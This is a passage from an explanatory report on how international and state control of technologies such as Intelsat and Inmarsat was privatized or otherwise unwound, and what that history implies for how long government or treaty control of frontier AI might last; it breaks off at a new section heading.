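# How international and state control of strategic technologies has been undone, and what this implies for AI

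## What it means to unwind control of a technology

In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed the agreements that created Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, to own and run a single global satellite communications system. Its satellites covered every continent by 1969. Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, and it became a private company in 2001.

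*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a study from Forethought, a research group concerned with the transition to advanced AI, proposes Intelsat's early years as a model for a multi-country project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match the best human experts at nearly all economically valuable mental work. The study mostly covers how the allies came to sign within two years, and how weighted votes kept the United States in charge while giving the others some say. It discusses the end of the arrangement in only a few lines, attributing it to competition and the fading of the Cold War motives that had brought the United States in. Intelsat's owners gave up control of it 37 years after they set it up, although it had by then done most of what its founders wanted. If governments took control of advanced AI because it was dangerous,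 it is an open question whether their control would last as long as the danger, and whether it would stop afterwards.

### Terms

Pooled control means that several states own or operate a technology together through a treaty body, as they did with Intelsat. State control means that one government owns or operates it, directly or through a public corporation. Privatization transfers publicly owned assets or operations to private owners. A residual body is a small public organization that governments sometimes leave behind after privatizing to enforce any remaining public duties. Unwinding, the broadest of these terms, covers anything that ends pooled or state control or leaves it in name only, whether by sale, dissolution, expiry or disuse.

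The term "state control" needs a clear definition, because current talk of "nationalizing" AI covers many measures that fall short of it. Such talk became more public in early 2026, when the US Department of War and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over military uses of AI. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word can obscure as much as it clarifies. *Soft Nationalization* describes the traditional sense, in which a state takes ownership of private assets, but expects the US government instead to gain influence over AI companies through a growing set of policy levers. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, already counts such levers as nationalization, listing equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts, export controls and the allocation of computing power. He mentions reports that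 OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake.

By the definition above, a 5 percent stake is not state control. It gives the government a claim on profits but leaves the company's managers to decide what to train. A government can also give up such a stake easily. Germany took 20 percent of Lufthansa at the height of the pandemic in 2020 and sold its last shares in 2022, at a profit of about 760 million euros, according to *Država kao dioničar* ("The State as Shareholder") in the Croatian technology magazine Bug. The same article describes Senator Bernie Sanders's much larger proposal to move half the ownership of the leading AI companies into a public fund. Whether that would amount to state control depends on who votes the shares.

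### Five forms of unwinding

Public control of a technology has ended in five main ways.

- Sale of the whole: in the 1950s the US government sold off the synthetic rubber industry that it had built during the Second World War.
- Sale with residual oversight: Inmarsat, a treaty organization that provided satellite communications to ships, became a private company in 1999, and a small intergovernmental body stayed on to make sure that it kept up its maritime safety services.
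- Sale followed by return to the state: the United States turned its Landsat earth-observation satellites over to a private company in 1985 and brought the programme back into government by a law of 1992.
- Disuse of powers that stay on the books: the Euratom treaty of 1957 gave a European agency the exclusive right to contract for nuclear fuel, but in practice the agency mostly approves contracts that companies have negotiated for themselves.
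- Dissolution or expiry: CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated their Cold War export controls, shut down in 1994.

The forms of unwinding differ in how much action they require. A sale requires a decision, usually by a legislature or an assembly of member states, which gives opponents a date on which to object. Disuse requires no decision, while expiry puts the burden on those who want to keep the arrangement, because a sunset clause ends it on a set date or event unless the parties renew it. Writers on AI have taken up the example of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls it perhaps the closest existing agreement to the kind it studies. START had a 15-year limit, an option to extend by five years, and a right to withdraw on six months'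 notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized a party's supreme interests. It capped weapons that each side continued to own and operate, so it never pooled control, but an AI agreement could use the same clauses.

One arrangement can pass through several of these forms. New START, a later treaty in the same line, came within a month of expiring before the parties renewed it for five years, and Russia then suspended its participation before the extension ended. Sales are not always permanent either. France bought back the outstanding shares and bonds of the electricity company EDF in 2023 for 8.56 billion euros. In 2025 it became the largest shareholder in the satellite operator Eutelsat, with about 29.65 percent, according to Bug. Eutelsat began as a European treaty organization and a regional competitor of Intelsat.

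### Ownership, operation and duty

Ownership of the assets, their operation and the public duty they served can each end at a different time, and different parties often hold them from the beginning. Intelsat's members put up the capital and owned the system, but a private American company, COMSAT, managed it for the first 15 years. The US government had created COMSAT by statute in 1962 for this purpose, and COMSAT hired other companies by competitive tender to develop the technology. When the members renegotiated their agreements, management passed from COMSAT to Intelsat itself over a transition that ran until 1979. The members kept ownership for another 22 years.

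Intelsat also had a duty to serve, since it existed to reach countries that a purely commercial network would have neglected. Forethought notes that Intelsat's rules against price discrimination gave developing countries lower prices than they would otherwise have paid. A private owner has no reason of its own to continue this service. Governments that want it to survive a sale must therefore write it into a contract or treaty as a public service obligation (a duty to provide something the market might not) and have somebody enforce it.

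A government can also give up operation of a technology while keeping ownership. When the US government sold its uranium enrichment company, USEC, in 1998, it kept the old enrichment plants and leased them to the new private company. The Norwegian state owns 67 percent of the oil company Equinor but, as a matter of principle, keeps ownership separate from both regulation and daily management. According to Bug, the reasoning is that whoever owns and regulates at the same time stops doing either honestly.

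### What an AI handoff is

A handoff is a transfer of control over frontier AI from its developers to a state or international body, or from one such body to another. (AI safety researchers also use the word in a different sense, for people delegating their own work to AI systems.) Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and private companies build most of it today. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as saying that it might be better for artificial general intelligence to be a government project, though he did not think this very likely on the current path.

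The most concrete design for an international handoff is the draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The paper describes the draft as tentative and "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but major ones, such as whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more existing companies to do the development. They would have to replace this interim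 arrangement with a definitive one within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that came first.

This design separates ownership, operation and duty, much as Intelsat did. Investors hold equity, companies do the work under contract, and the duty to prevent dangerous development rests on the ban on outside training. The protection would survive a privatization if the members sold all their equity but kept the ban. If the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, it would be worse for the members to keep every share but stop enforcing the ban, and without a sale the change would be easier to miss.

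The draft also guards against the strongest member taking everything for itself, an ending not covered by the five forms. All founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Each would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained system, so that nobody could use the weights without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The stated reason for both measures is possible defection by the United States.

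A handoff need not involve ownership. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which no party may develop artificial superintelligence or permit activities that materially advance toward it. Where lesser AI work is acceptable only under international supervision, only parties to the treaty may do it or own the chips for it. Companies might keep their buildings and patents, but they would no longer decide what they may build. Such a treaty transfers a duty and very little else, so the historical forms of unwinding most relevant to it are disuse and expiry.

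### Where "acute risk period" comes from

Many arguments for a handoff assume that the danger from AI has a most intense phase and that this phase can end. *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (Dewey, 2015) contains an earlier version of this idea. It supposes that at some point every AI development project would carry some risk of a catastrophe that humanity does not survive. If the risk per project is p and the risks are independent, the chance of surviving n projects is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5 percent, for illustration, that chance falls below one half by the 14th project and to about a tenth by the 45th. The chance of survival decays exponentially, in Dewey's words, "until the period of risk is ended". The paper identifies four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end it: international coordination, a "sovereign" AI (one that acts in the world on its own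 authority), a project that uses AI as a tool, or some other decisive technological advantage.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on making smarter-than-human AI safe, cited Dewey's paper in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017). The phrase "acute risk period" seems to have first appeared in a MIRI fundraising post that December. In that post, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. To reach one, humanity would need a stable period to work out what it wants and how to get it, because irreversible decisions made under strong time pressure would probably go catastrophically wrong. Before that, somebody would have to end the acute risk period, during which AGI might cause an existential catastrophe at any time over the next few decades. Ending it would take a risk-mitigating technology, most likely one developed with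 the help of an early AGI limited to a small set of engineering tasks.

MIRI left open who would do this. The developer might be anything from a small start-up to a multinational collaboration, provided it had strong security, a commitment to the common good and "trustworthy command", among other things. A follow-up post, *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, explained that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, not a plan for MIRI to carry out. According to a comment on that post, trustworthy command required that non-technical leaders not object if the technical leaders had to delete the code or abort the project. Any organization would find that condition hard to meet for a month, and harder still through several changes of government.

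Nate Soares, who led MIRI when it published the 2017 post, later used the phrase in *A central AI alignment problem*, an essay on why AI is hard to control. He advised developers to give the first AGI systems only modest tasks, enough to "end the acute risk period". Those systems should then hand the direction of the future to a process that would dependably choose good aims. The plan therefore includes a second transfer, in which whoever ends the danger is supposed to give up control.

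### How long a handoff would have to last

Here, the acute risk period is the time during which advanced AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe because adequate safeguards are not yet in place. In the 2017 picture, a technology ended this period and political institutions played a small part. By 2024, the leading answer in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* was that humanity coordinates worldwide to prevent powerful AGI for "long enough" to find another way out of its fragile state, such as enhancing human intelligence or copying human minds into computers. Nobody knows how many years that would take. On this view, safety in the meantime depends entirely on the political arrangement, so its durability matters as much as its design.

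Dewey's arithmetic shows what happens if control fails early. Suppose a treaty body stops all dangerous projects for thirty years and then dissolves, with the risk per project unchanged. The chance of avoiding catastrophe then resumes its decline from where it stopped. People living during those thirty years benefit from the pause, but the eventual outcome improves only if someone uses the time to reduce the risk.

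How long control must last depends on what the safeguards turn out to be. If a protective technology makes it impossible for anyone to cause a catastrophe with AI, control can lapse once that technology is in place. If the safeguard is only knowledge of how to build AI safely, a careless developer can still ignore it, and Dewey thought it possible that many projects would be unable or unwilling to make the necessary investment. In that case, some form of control might have to continue indefinitely.

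Controlling a technology indefinitely is also dangerous. Forethought lists concentration and abuse of power, along with reduced innovation, as drawbacks of an international project compared with regulated private companies. It wants the project to avoid locking in major decisions where it can. Supermajority rules and divided keys, which make it hard for a few members to break up a body too soon, can make it just as hard to close the body when its work is done.

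Several kinds of evidence bear on how long public control lasts. Treaties, statutes and audits document how control was undone in the main cases, and arrangements that held provide a comparison. Political scientists and economists have counted how often treaties, international organizations and state ownership end, and have developed formal theories of why governments keep control or give it up. The AI proposals either contain clauses about their own termination or conspicuously lack them. The famous cases, including Intelsat, are studied as examples of unwinding because they ended, so they can show how control ends but not how often.

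## Intelsat: from treaty organization to private company

The provisional agreements of 1964 gave the United States about 60 percent of the votes, and the rules for admitting new members kept its share above half. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, ended that majority by capping any country's vote on the governing board at 40 percent.

Each member state, or party, sent diplomats to an Assembly of Parties, which met every two years to set general policy and gave every state one vote. Each party also named a signatory, in most countries the state telephone company, to pay for its share of the satellites and provide the services at home. The signatories' representatives on a Board of Governors made the business decisions, including what to buy and what to charge. Each signatory invested in proportion to its country's use of the system and got votes on the board in proportion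 to its investment. Katkin, a law professor, reports in *Communication Breakdown?* (2005) that about 22 percent of Intelsat's traffic in 1999 started or ended in the United States, so the American signatory, COMSAT, supplied about 22 percent of the capital and cast that share of the board's votes.

By 2000 the treaty was still in force, but governments no longer owned most of Intelsat. Katkin reports that 63 private signatories held about 70 percent of the equity and 80 government agencies held the rest. COMSAT had been private from the beginning, and other countries had since privatized their telephone companies, so many of Intelsat's owners now answered to shareholders.

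### Competition from satellites and cables

A clause in the permanent agreements protected Intelsat from rivals. If a member wanted a separate satellite system for its international public traffic, the Assembly could object that the system would cause "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. The justification was that a rival could take the busy routes, which paid for the rest, and leave Intelsat with the countries that were expensive to serve. According to Katkin, Intelsat probably could not enforce an objection if a member ignored it. In practice, Intelsat approved several regional systems, starting with Eutelsat in 1979.

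The United States then went much further on November 28, 1984, when President Reagan determined that the national interest required separate international satellite systems. Two months later Intelsat adopted a resolution urging its members not to take part in any such system between the United States and Europe. The United States was the only one of the 109 members that did not support the resolution. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American communications companies, soon authorized the first such system anyway, and Intelsat never used the harm clause to try to stop it. PanAmSat, a company based in Connecticut, launched its first satellite in 1988.

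The strongest member had ended the monopoly without leaving Intelsat or breaking its treaty in any way the others were prepared to contest. The ban on outside training in Forethought's draft AI treaty would be similarly tested if the treaty's strongest member licensed a domestic rival.

Intelsat would have lost its dominance even without this decision, though perhaps more slowly. AT&T completed the first transoceanic fibre-optic cable in 1988, and the first one across the Pacific entered service in 1991. By 1996, fibre cables between the United States and countries overseas carried three times as much ordinary telephone traffic as satellites did, and six times as much traffic on leased private lines. By the end of the decade, Intelsat owned fewer than 20 of the more than 200 commercial communications satellites in geostationary orbit. In 1962 many members of Congress had expected a global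 satellite system to be a natural monopoly, a business that one supplier can run more cheaply than several, but thirty years later few people could have believed that.

### Why both sides wanted privatization

Intelsat's competitors objected to its legal privileges. As a treaty organization, it paid no national income tax. Courts could not hear suits against it or enforce judgments on its assets, and nobody could compel it to hand over documents. One competitor, Alpha Lyracom, sued COMSAT under antitrust law, alleging among other things that COMSAT and Intelsat had organized a boycott of rival systems. A federal appeals court dismissed the suit in 1991, reasoning that Congress had created COMSAT to wield monopoly power together with its foreign partners. Competitors also complained that in some countries the signatory, which part-owned Intelsat, issued the licences for satellite spectrum,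 so a rival needed its permission to enter the market.

Intelsat's managers described the same arrangement as a burden. Conny Kullman, its Director General, told Congress in 1998 that Intelsat had to connect every point on the globe, charge without discrimination, and reach consensus among 143 parties and signatories to decide anything. It also could not sell directly to end users. The Board of Governors later listed seven reasons why the structure could not last. One was that the owners' unlimited liability for Intelsat's debts made them cautious about new investment. Another was that decisions were slow and competitors could watch them being made.

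Both complaints could be true, since immunity from lawsuits does not help a company raise capital. Katkin quotes Rob Frieden, who wrote in 1996 that American officials seemed to be following a "simple political calculus" that because Intelsat and its competitors both wanted change, some kind of change had to be reasonable. But many representatives of developing countries that depended on Intelsat did not expect private operators to connect the whole world as the treaty organization had.

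At a meeting in 1999, the Assembly of Parties resolved to turn Intelsat into an ordinary company and to keep a residual body to protect countries that depended on its service. Before the main transfer, Intelsat moved some of its satellites into a separate company, New Skies Satellites.

### How Congress set the terms

Congress passed the ORBIT Act (the Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act) in March 2000, several months after Intelsat had decided to privatize. The Act came too late to cause that decision, but American pressure probably did much to bring it about. The House of Representatives had passed a similar bill by 403 votes to 16 in 1998, and American diplomats had been working for privatization inside Intelsat for more than five years. The State Department's coordinator for communications policy told Congress that no legislation was necessary.

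The Act did determine the form of privatization. The new company had to be an ordinary stock corporation under the law of a country that had joined the World Trade Organization's agreement on basic telecommunications, and it could not keep any of the old immunities. The residual body could not own any part of it, and the former signatories had to dilute their ownership through a public share offering. Under the Act, Intelsat also had to stop using the harm clause to vet its rivals.

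Congress could not amend a treaty among more than 140 states, but it could control the US licences that the new company would need. Satellite operators obtain orbital positions through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency that deals only with governments. The United States had filed Intelsat's applications there for decades as a formality. As a treaty organization, Intelsat needed no national licence, but a private company would. On January 18, 2000, two months before the Act passed, Intelsat's intended successor applied to the FCC for licences covering 17 satellites in orbit and ten planned ones. The FCC granted them that August on condition that the privatization went ahead, and the Act required the FCC to judge whether the privatization met the new criteria.

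The other source of leverage was the American market. The Act froze the expansion of Intelsat's services to and from the United States from the day it took effect. If Intelsat missed its deadlines, it could lose most of its existing American business apart from core telephone services and occasional television transmissions. Complying would allow it to sell communications within the United States for the first time, including satellite television and retail internet access.

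Intelsat's board had chosen Britain as a backup in case the American licences came with unacceptable terms. A British licence would have solved the registration problem but would not have opened the American market. The European Commission warned in August 2000 that the Act might conflict with American trade commitments, and that the European Union might bring a dispute at the World Trade Organization if Washington used the Act against European interests. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found in *Telecommunications* (2004) that no dispute arose, because Intelsat met the Act's terms and the FCC never had to deny it a licence.

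The United States had one vote in the Assembly and about a fifth of the votes on the board, yet it set the conditions on which the other members' property became a private company. Limits on its voting power gave those members little protection, because its leverage came from a market and a licensing system outside the organization.

### The transfer and the sale

The Assembly approved the plan unanimously in November 2000. On July 18, 2001, Intelsat transferred its satellites and nearly all its other assets and debts to a group of companies under a Bermuda holding company, Intelsat Ltd. The transferred assets were worth about $3 billion. An American subsidiary held the FCC licences.

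Intelsat's members privatized it before the treaty amendments that made the change permanent were ratified, and applied the new text provisionally in the meantime. The amendments needed ratification by two-thirds of the member states, or 96 of them, and the 96th did not ratify until September 2004. They came into force that November, more than three years after the private company took over the satellites.

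Privatization in 2001 changed the law that applied to Intelsat more than it changed who owned it. Each signatory received shares in the private company in proportion to its investment. GAO calculated that former signatories owned 86.1 percent of Intelsat Ltd. on the day of the transfer and still owned 76.6 percent in May 2004. The 2004 figure includes the stake of COMSAT, which the defence company Lockheed Martin had bought in 2000. Without that stake, the figure is 54.8 percent.

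The public share offering was supposed to complete the change but never took place. The Act had set a deadline of October 2001, which Congress and the FCC extended several times, partly because of poor market conditions. Intelsat registered for an offering in March 2004 and withdrew the registration in May. In August it agreed to sell itself to four private investment firms. The sale would remove the signatories without a public offering, and in October Congress amended the Act to allow it. The sale closed on January 28, 2005, for $5 billion, made up of $3 billion in cash and $2 billion in debt that the buyers assumed. According to Katkin, Intelsat seems to have taken on much of that debt only days before.

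The FCC ruled in April 2005 that the sale satisfied the Act. American law still barred the former signatories from regaining a controlling interest, individually or together, which would have made it harder for the members to reverse the sale if they had later regretted it.

### Did the Act open foreign markets?

Congress had justified the Act partly as a way to help American satellite companies compete abroad. GAO looked into this between February and June 2004, interviewing five satellite companies, six specialist scholars and lawyers, and officials from four US agencies and the new residual body. All five companies said access to markets outside the United States had improved, and four of the six experts agreed.

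Few of them credited the Act. The five companies and four of the experts pointed to the World Trade Organization's agreements, under which members had committed to open their telecommunications markets. Some also mentioned the worldwide trend towards privatizing telephone companies. Several said access had already been improving when Congress passed the Act. Only one company thought the Act had helped, by breaking the ownership link between national telephone companies and Intelsat, which made those companies more willing to buy capacity elsewhere.

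This is weak evidence, since GAO collected opinions from a handful of people and did not measure access. The companies also had an interest in the answer, because some of them wanted the FCC to do more on their behalf. But that interest would more likely have led them to praise the Act than to dismiss it. Their account also fits the chronology, since the trade commitments took effect in 1998, two years before the Act and three before Intelsat became private. If the respondents were right, much of the public benefit that Congress expected from dismantling Intelsat was already coming from the trade commitments.

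### What the members kept

The treaty organization survived under a new abbreviation, ITSO, but owned no satellites. Its main job was to make sure the company kept three promises: to maintain global coverage and connections, serve the countries that depended on it, and give all users access without discrimination. A public services agreement signed in 2001 made these promises binding on the company. Kullman signed it for both sides, as Director General of the old organization and chief executive of the new company.

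A lifeline contract also guaranteed capacity at protected prices, for a fixed number of years, to customers in countries that relied heavily on Intelsat and had low incomes or few telephone lines.

The members also kept a claim to the orbital positions and radio frequencies that Intelsat had accumulated, which they call their "Common Heritage". ITSO's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) notes that the member states had once let Intelsat's system take priority over their national and regional satellites. The United States and Britain hold the registrations at the ITU and license the company to use them, but the treaty obliges both governments to consult ITSO and report to it. In 2007 the members approved an amendment to strengthen the claim, and it came into force in January 2017. Under the amendment, if the company gives up a frequency, misuses it or declares bankruptcy, the two governments may license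 that frequency only to an operator that has signed a public services agreement.

### Katkin's forecast and the bankruptcy

In 2005, Katkin asked whether these safeguards were enough. He considered the risk that the company might fail or abandon its poorest customers, and the risk that the US government might use its authority over the company to cut "rogue states" off from the world's communications. He judged both risks remote. The company had to serve developing countries at rates no higher than before privatization, and he thought this commitment would survive a bankruptcy. He also found that existing American law strongly protected Intelsat's ability to serve every country. Congress could change the law, but US trade commitments, among other things, would make that difficult.

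On May 13, 2020, Intelsat filed for reorganization under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, which lets a company keep operating while it renegotiates its debts. Its relations with ITSO had already broken down over funding. The public services agreement had secured ITSO's funding only for the first twelve years, after which the two had to negotiate the amount in good faith. They agreed on amounts for 2013 to 2019 but then reached an impasse. ITSO began arbitration in November 2019, but the bankruptcy halted it.

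Intelsat then claimed that bankruptcy law entitled it to abandon the public services agreement altogether. With a court's approval, a bankrupt company may reject an "executory" contract, one in which both sides still have substantial duties to perform. ITSO's *Análisis jurídico acerca de si el Acuerdo de Servicios Públicos* (2026), an opinion by its outside legal adviser, records that Intelsat never carried out the threat. The adviser argues that it could not have done so, because ITSO would have to keep performing its duties even if the company defaulted, and the agreement therefore does not meet the usual definition of an executory contract. The adviser also argues that the agreement is not a commercial contract at all, because governments settled its content and the company gave nothing of value in return.

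That last point is hard to reconcile with ITSO's annual report, which describes the company's public duties as obligations it accepted in exchange for the satellites and orbital rights. A court might well have noticed the conflict. Intelsat dropped the matter, so Katkin's legal prediction held, but no court ruled on it.

The duty remained in force after ITSO lost the ability to check whether Intelsat was meeting it. ITSO's *Contribution from the Director General on ToRs 1, 3 and 5* (2025) describes how the arrangement failed. If Intelsat did not pay, ITSO's remedy was arbitration, which it needed Intelsat's money to fund. A reserve for such disputes started at $500,000 and rose to about $620,000 in 2013, and the agreement provided for no further additions. After a settlement in October 2020, ITSO relied on short-term deals and help from some of its member states, which it had not repaid by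 May 2025. Intelsat also stopped supplying all the information it had agreed to provide. For 2025, ITSO reported that it could not tell whether Intelsat had fully met its public duties.

Nearly all of this account comes from ITSO, a party to the dispute. Intelsat's side appears only briefly in the trade press. Forrester (2020), in *Intelsat vs ITSO court hearing delayed*, reported that the company denied some of the claims and objected to paying for expensive trips to Davos. Intelsat may have had a fair complaint about spending, but a company that can decide how much money its supervisor receives has a great deal of power over the supervision.

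The lifeline contract has also ended. ITSO's 2025 paper says it terminated at least three years earlier but gives no reason. The contract always had a limited term, so it may simply have expired. The treaty and the public services agreement still contain the general duty to serve lifeline customers, but the specific guarantees of capacity and price were in the contract. In ITSO's *DG Contribution on WG Recommendations* (2026), the Director General asked for new measures to ensure that the company keeps serving these customers. The annual report names no country that has lost its connection. Many dependent countries can now also buy capacity from operators that did not exist in 2001, which may be why the contract ended quietly.

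### American power over the spectrum

Katkin's forecast about sanctions has not had a comparable test. ITSO's published chronology lists no American order to disconnect a country. Intelsat moved its legal seat to Luxembourg in 2009, but the United States still licensed many of its most important frequencies.

Washington did use its authority over those frequencies for a domestic purpose. In 2020 the FCC decided to clear part of the C band, which satellites had long used, for US mobile networks and to pay satellite operators that moved out early. Intelsat, the Luxembourg satellite operator SES and others had formed a consortium to sell the spectrum privately and share the proceeds, but the FCC held a public auction instead. SES then claimed in the bankruptcy case that Intelsat had repudiated the consortium agreement. Buehler (2022) reported in *Intelsat Not Liable for Contract Breach, Judge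 Rules* that the court found for Intelsat because the FCC's decision to hold an auction had nullified the deal.

The C band is also one of the bands in which the United States holds the frequencies that member states regard as their Common Heritage. Two companies went to court over the proceeds of clearing the band, and those states took no part in the lawsuit.

### ITSO under SES

SES agreed to buy Intelsat in April 2024 for $3.1 billion in cash, according to Advanced Television's *Intelsat bankruptcy*, and completed the purchase on July 17, 2025. The public services agreement binds the company's successors, so it passed to SES automatically. When the FCC approved the takeover, it confirmed that the purchase left those obligations unchanged.

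ITSO's position has improved since then. It has 149 member states, and SES has signed an agreement to fund it through the end of fiscal year 2028. The annual report calls the takeover the beginning of a new era. The improvement seems to come more from the new owner's attitude than from any new power for ITSO, since the public services agreement that Intelsat resisted for years has not changed. ITSO and SES will have to negotiate again when the funding runs out.

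The members had considered rewriting the agreement while relations with Intelsat were bad, and in 2025 the then Director General suggested financial penalties for non-performance. In ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre las posibles revisiones* (2026), his successor recommends letting the relationship with SES develop before proposing amendments. The agenda for ITSO's assembly of September 30 to October 2, 2026, included possible revisions to the agreement and the legal opinion on bankruptcy. SES must consent to any amendment, and the Director General concedes that it has no pressing reason to do so.

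## Inmarsat: a private operator under a small treaty body

Inmarsat began as a safety project. In 1973 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, decided to set up a satellite communications system for ships. Governments adopted a treaty for it in 1976 and service began from London in 1982, according to the history published by IMSO, the residual body that now oversees the company. Its structure resembled Intelsat's, with a council instead of a Board of Governors.

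The 1988 amendments to IMO's main safety treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), made Inmarsat's service part of the Global Maritime Distress and Safety System, the network through which a ship in trouble alerts rescuers and receives weather and navigation warnings. On international voyages, the system's rules now bind all ships of 300 gross tonnage and over, and passenger ships with more than twelve passengers. IMO therefore had its own reason to care who ran the satellites, because if Inmarsat had stopped the service, ships could have carried the required equipment and been unable to reach anyone with it.

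### Nine years of negotiation

Inmarsat's first Director General, Olof Lundberg, told the member governments in 1989 that the organization needed to act more commercially. *The Privatization of Inmarsat* (Sagar 1998) describes the nine years of talks that followed. Sagar was a senior attorney at Inmarsat, so his account probably favors the managers who wanted change, but he reports the objections in some detail.

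Until 1993 the members looked for ways to adjust the treaty organization without replacing it. Then private companies such as Iridium and Globalstar announced plans for handheld satellite phones, and Inmarsat wanted to build its own system. Its rules required every signatory to contribute in proportion to its share, and some refused. The signatories, like Intelsat's owners, had unlimited liability, and some thought the project too risky. Others dealt mainly in maritime communications and had little interest in phones for use on land. Inmarsat could not raise the money from outside investors either, so the council put the project into a separate private company, ICO, which would compete with Inmarsat in some markets. In 1996 the council also turned down a satellite navigation service, because many signatories would not put in more capital under the existing structure.

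Some governments also objected to Inmarsat's tax exemption and legal immunities. Developed countries with private telephone companies and large investments in Inmarsat pressed hardest for privatization. A more mixed group, including many developing countries, accepted some reform but wanted the treaty organization to keep operating the satellites. Some feared that a profit-seeking company would decide their markets were not worth serving. They had an equal voice in the Assembly but would have very little influence as small shareholders.

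As a compromise that would have kept pooled control, the members considered a corporation created by treaty, with shares and a commercial board. Their legal advisers doubted that courts in every country would recognize its owners' limited liability, a problem that a company under ordinary national law did not have. The signatories would not take the risk, so the members dropped the idea.

In early 1996 the Assembly set five principles for any new structure: continued distress and safety services, access without discrimination, service to all areas that needed it (including remote ones), peaceful use, and fair competition. Britain proposed the company model in February 1997. The council then deadlocked for six months, partly over whether the company should have to list its shares on a stock exchange. The Assembly approved the plan in April 1998. According to Sagar, nobody ever disputed that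 the maritime safety service should continue. IMO had worried about privatization, but its Maritime Safety Committee eventually accepted that continued government oversight would be enough.

The signatories also protected themselves. Many of them owned the ground stations that bought satellite capacity from Inmarsat and resold it to users. As a condition of the deal, for five years the new company had to keep selling them capacity at steadily falling prices and could not compete with them as a reseller.

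On April 15, 1999, Inmarsat's business passed to a British company, and the signatories exchanged their investments for its shares. The governments applied the treaty amendments provisionally, as Intelsat's members would two years later, and the amendments came into force only on July 31, 2001. In Inmarsat's *Shareholders' Agreement*, the new owners gave up any right to challenge that agreement in court on the ground that the amendments were provisional. A member that changed its mind during those two years would have found it hard to challenge the sale.

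### What IMSO could demand in 1999

The treaty organization survived as the International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO), with an assembly, a small secretariat and no satellites. Its authority over the company came mainly from a contract, the public services agreement (IMSO's French text, *Accord de services publics*, 1999). The agreement turned the five principles into duties of very unequal weight. The distress clause ran to more than a page and required Inmarsat to keep capacity available to ships at all times for distress alerts, rescue coordination and safety broadcasts. Inmarsat also had to consult IMO, through IMSO, before changing or withdrawing a service. The other four principles got a sentence or two each, and the company promised only to try to serve remote regions.

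IMSO could demand any information it reasonably needed to check compliance, including engineering studies, and had to report to IMO at least once a year on the distress service. The company paid £300,000 a year, adjusted for inflation, towards IMSO's costs and set up a £100,000 fund for arbitration and court cases. Unspent money went back to the company as a credit. If IMSO needed more, the two sides had to negotiate in good faith. Funding for ITSO, Intelsat's residual body, broke down under the same kind of arrangement. ITSO's *Chairman Document Combining all TORS* (2026) still lists minimum funding as a matter for its members to settle.

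IMSO also held a special share that let it veto changes to the parts of the company's constitution that protected the public duties. It kept ownership of the name "Inmarsat" and licensed it to the company without charge.

If IMSO thought the company had broken its obligations, it could insist on meeting the managers within two weeks and the directors within four. After that it could ask the board to call an extraordinary meeting of shareholders. It could also go to arbitration in London. The agreement expressly entitled it to court orders if the company failed in its distress service or discriminated by nationality. The arbitration clause did not cover the promises of peaceful use and fair competition. IMSO had no power to fine the company or take over its satellites.

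The founders did not assume that this arrangement would last. Sagar wrote that the members would review IMSO's existence once other companies could provide the distress service, and the agreement required the parties to look into this at least every five years. Inmarsat could give notice to leave once SOLAS admitted other satellite systems, but it would have to stay until IMO decided that other operators were meeting the requirements.

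### How competition gave IMSO more to do

By 2003 IMO expected other companies to join the distress system, and Denmark proposed that IMSO oversee them too. A working group of 28 member states debated the proposal (IMSO, 2003). The United States opposed it, arguing that new oversight and fees could discourage satellite companies from taking part, and that IMO should handle the matter itself. IMO's representative said that IMO relied on IMSO to assure the standard of Inmarsat's service, and that there was an "absolute need" to put every new provider under identical oversight. Governments could have given the job to the country sponsoring each provider, to IMO's own staff or to a new organization. The group reached no conclusion at that session.

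IMSO's mandate now covers every satellite system that IMO recognizes for distress communications, under a treaty its members last amended in October 2008. IMO later recognized Iridium after an assessment by IMSO (IMSO, *Today marks the 25th anniversary of a pivotal moment in maritime history*, 2024). China has sought the same recognition for its BeiDou message service. IMO also made IMSO the coordinator of its long-range ship-tracking system, in which IMSO audits data services across 119 countries each year. IMSO's membership has grown from 86 states at the time of the sale to 112.

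But IMSO lost most of its original duties over the same period. On October 6, 2008, four days after the treaty amendments, it wrote to Inmarsat that the 1999 agreement had to change. In 2014 both sides signed a letter that deleted the clauses on discrimination, peaceful use, remote areas and fair competition, retroactive to the date of IMSO's letter, without giving a reason. One likely reason is that it would have been unfair to hold Inmarsat to wider duties than the competitors IMSO was about to oversee as well.

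The countries that had worried in the 1990s about service to remote areas lost the contractual promise they had received. At the 2003 meeting, Denmark had wanted to give IMSO a way to pursue service to those areas, but some delegations feared a universal service obligation, and others replied that IMSO would be unable to enforce one in practice.

### The agreement of September 2025

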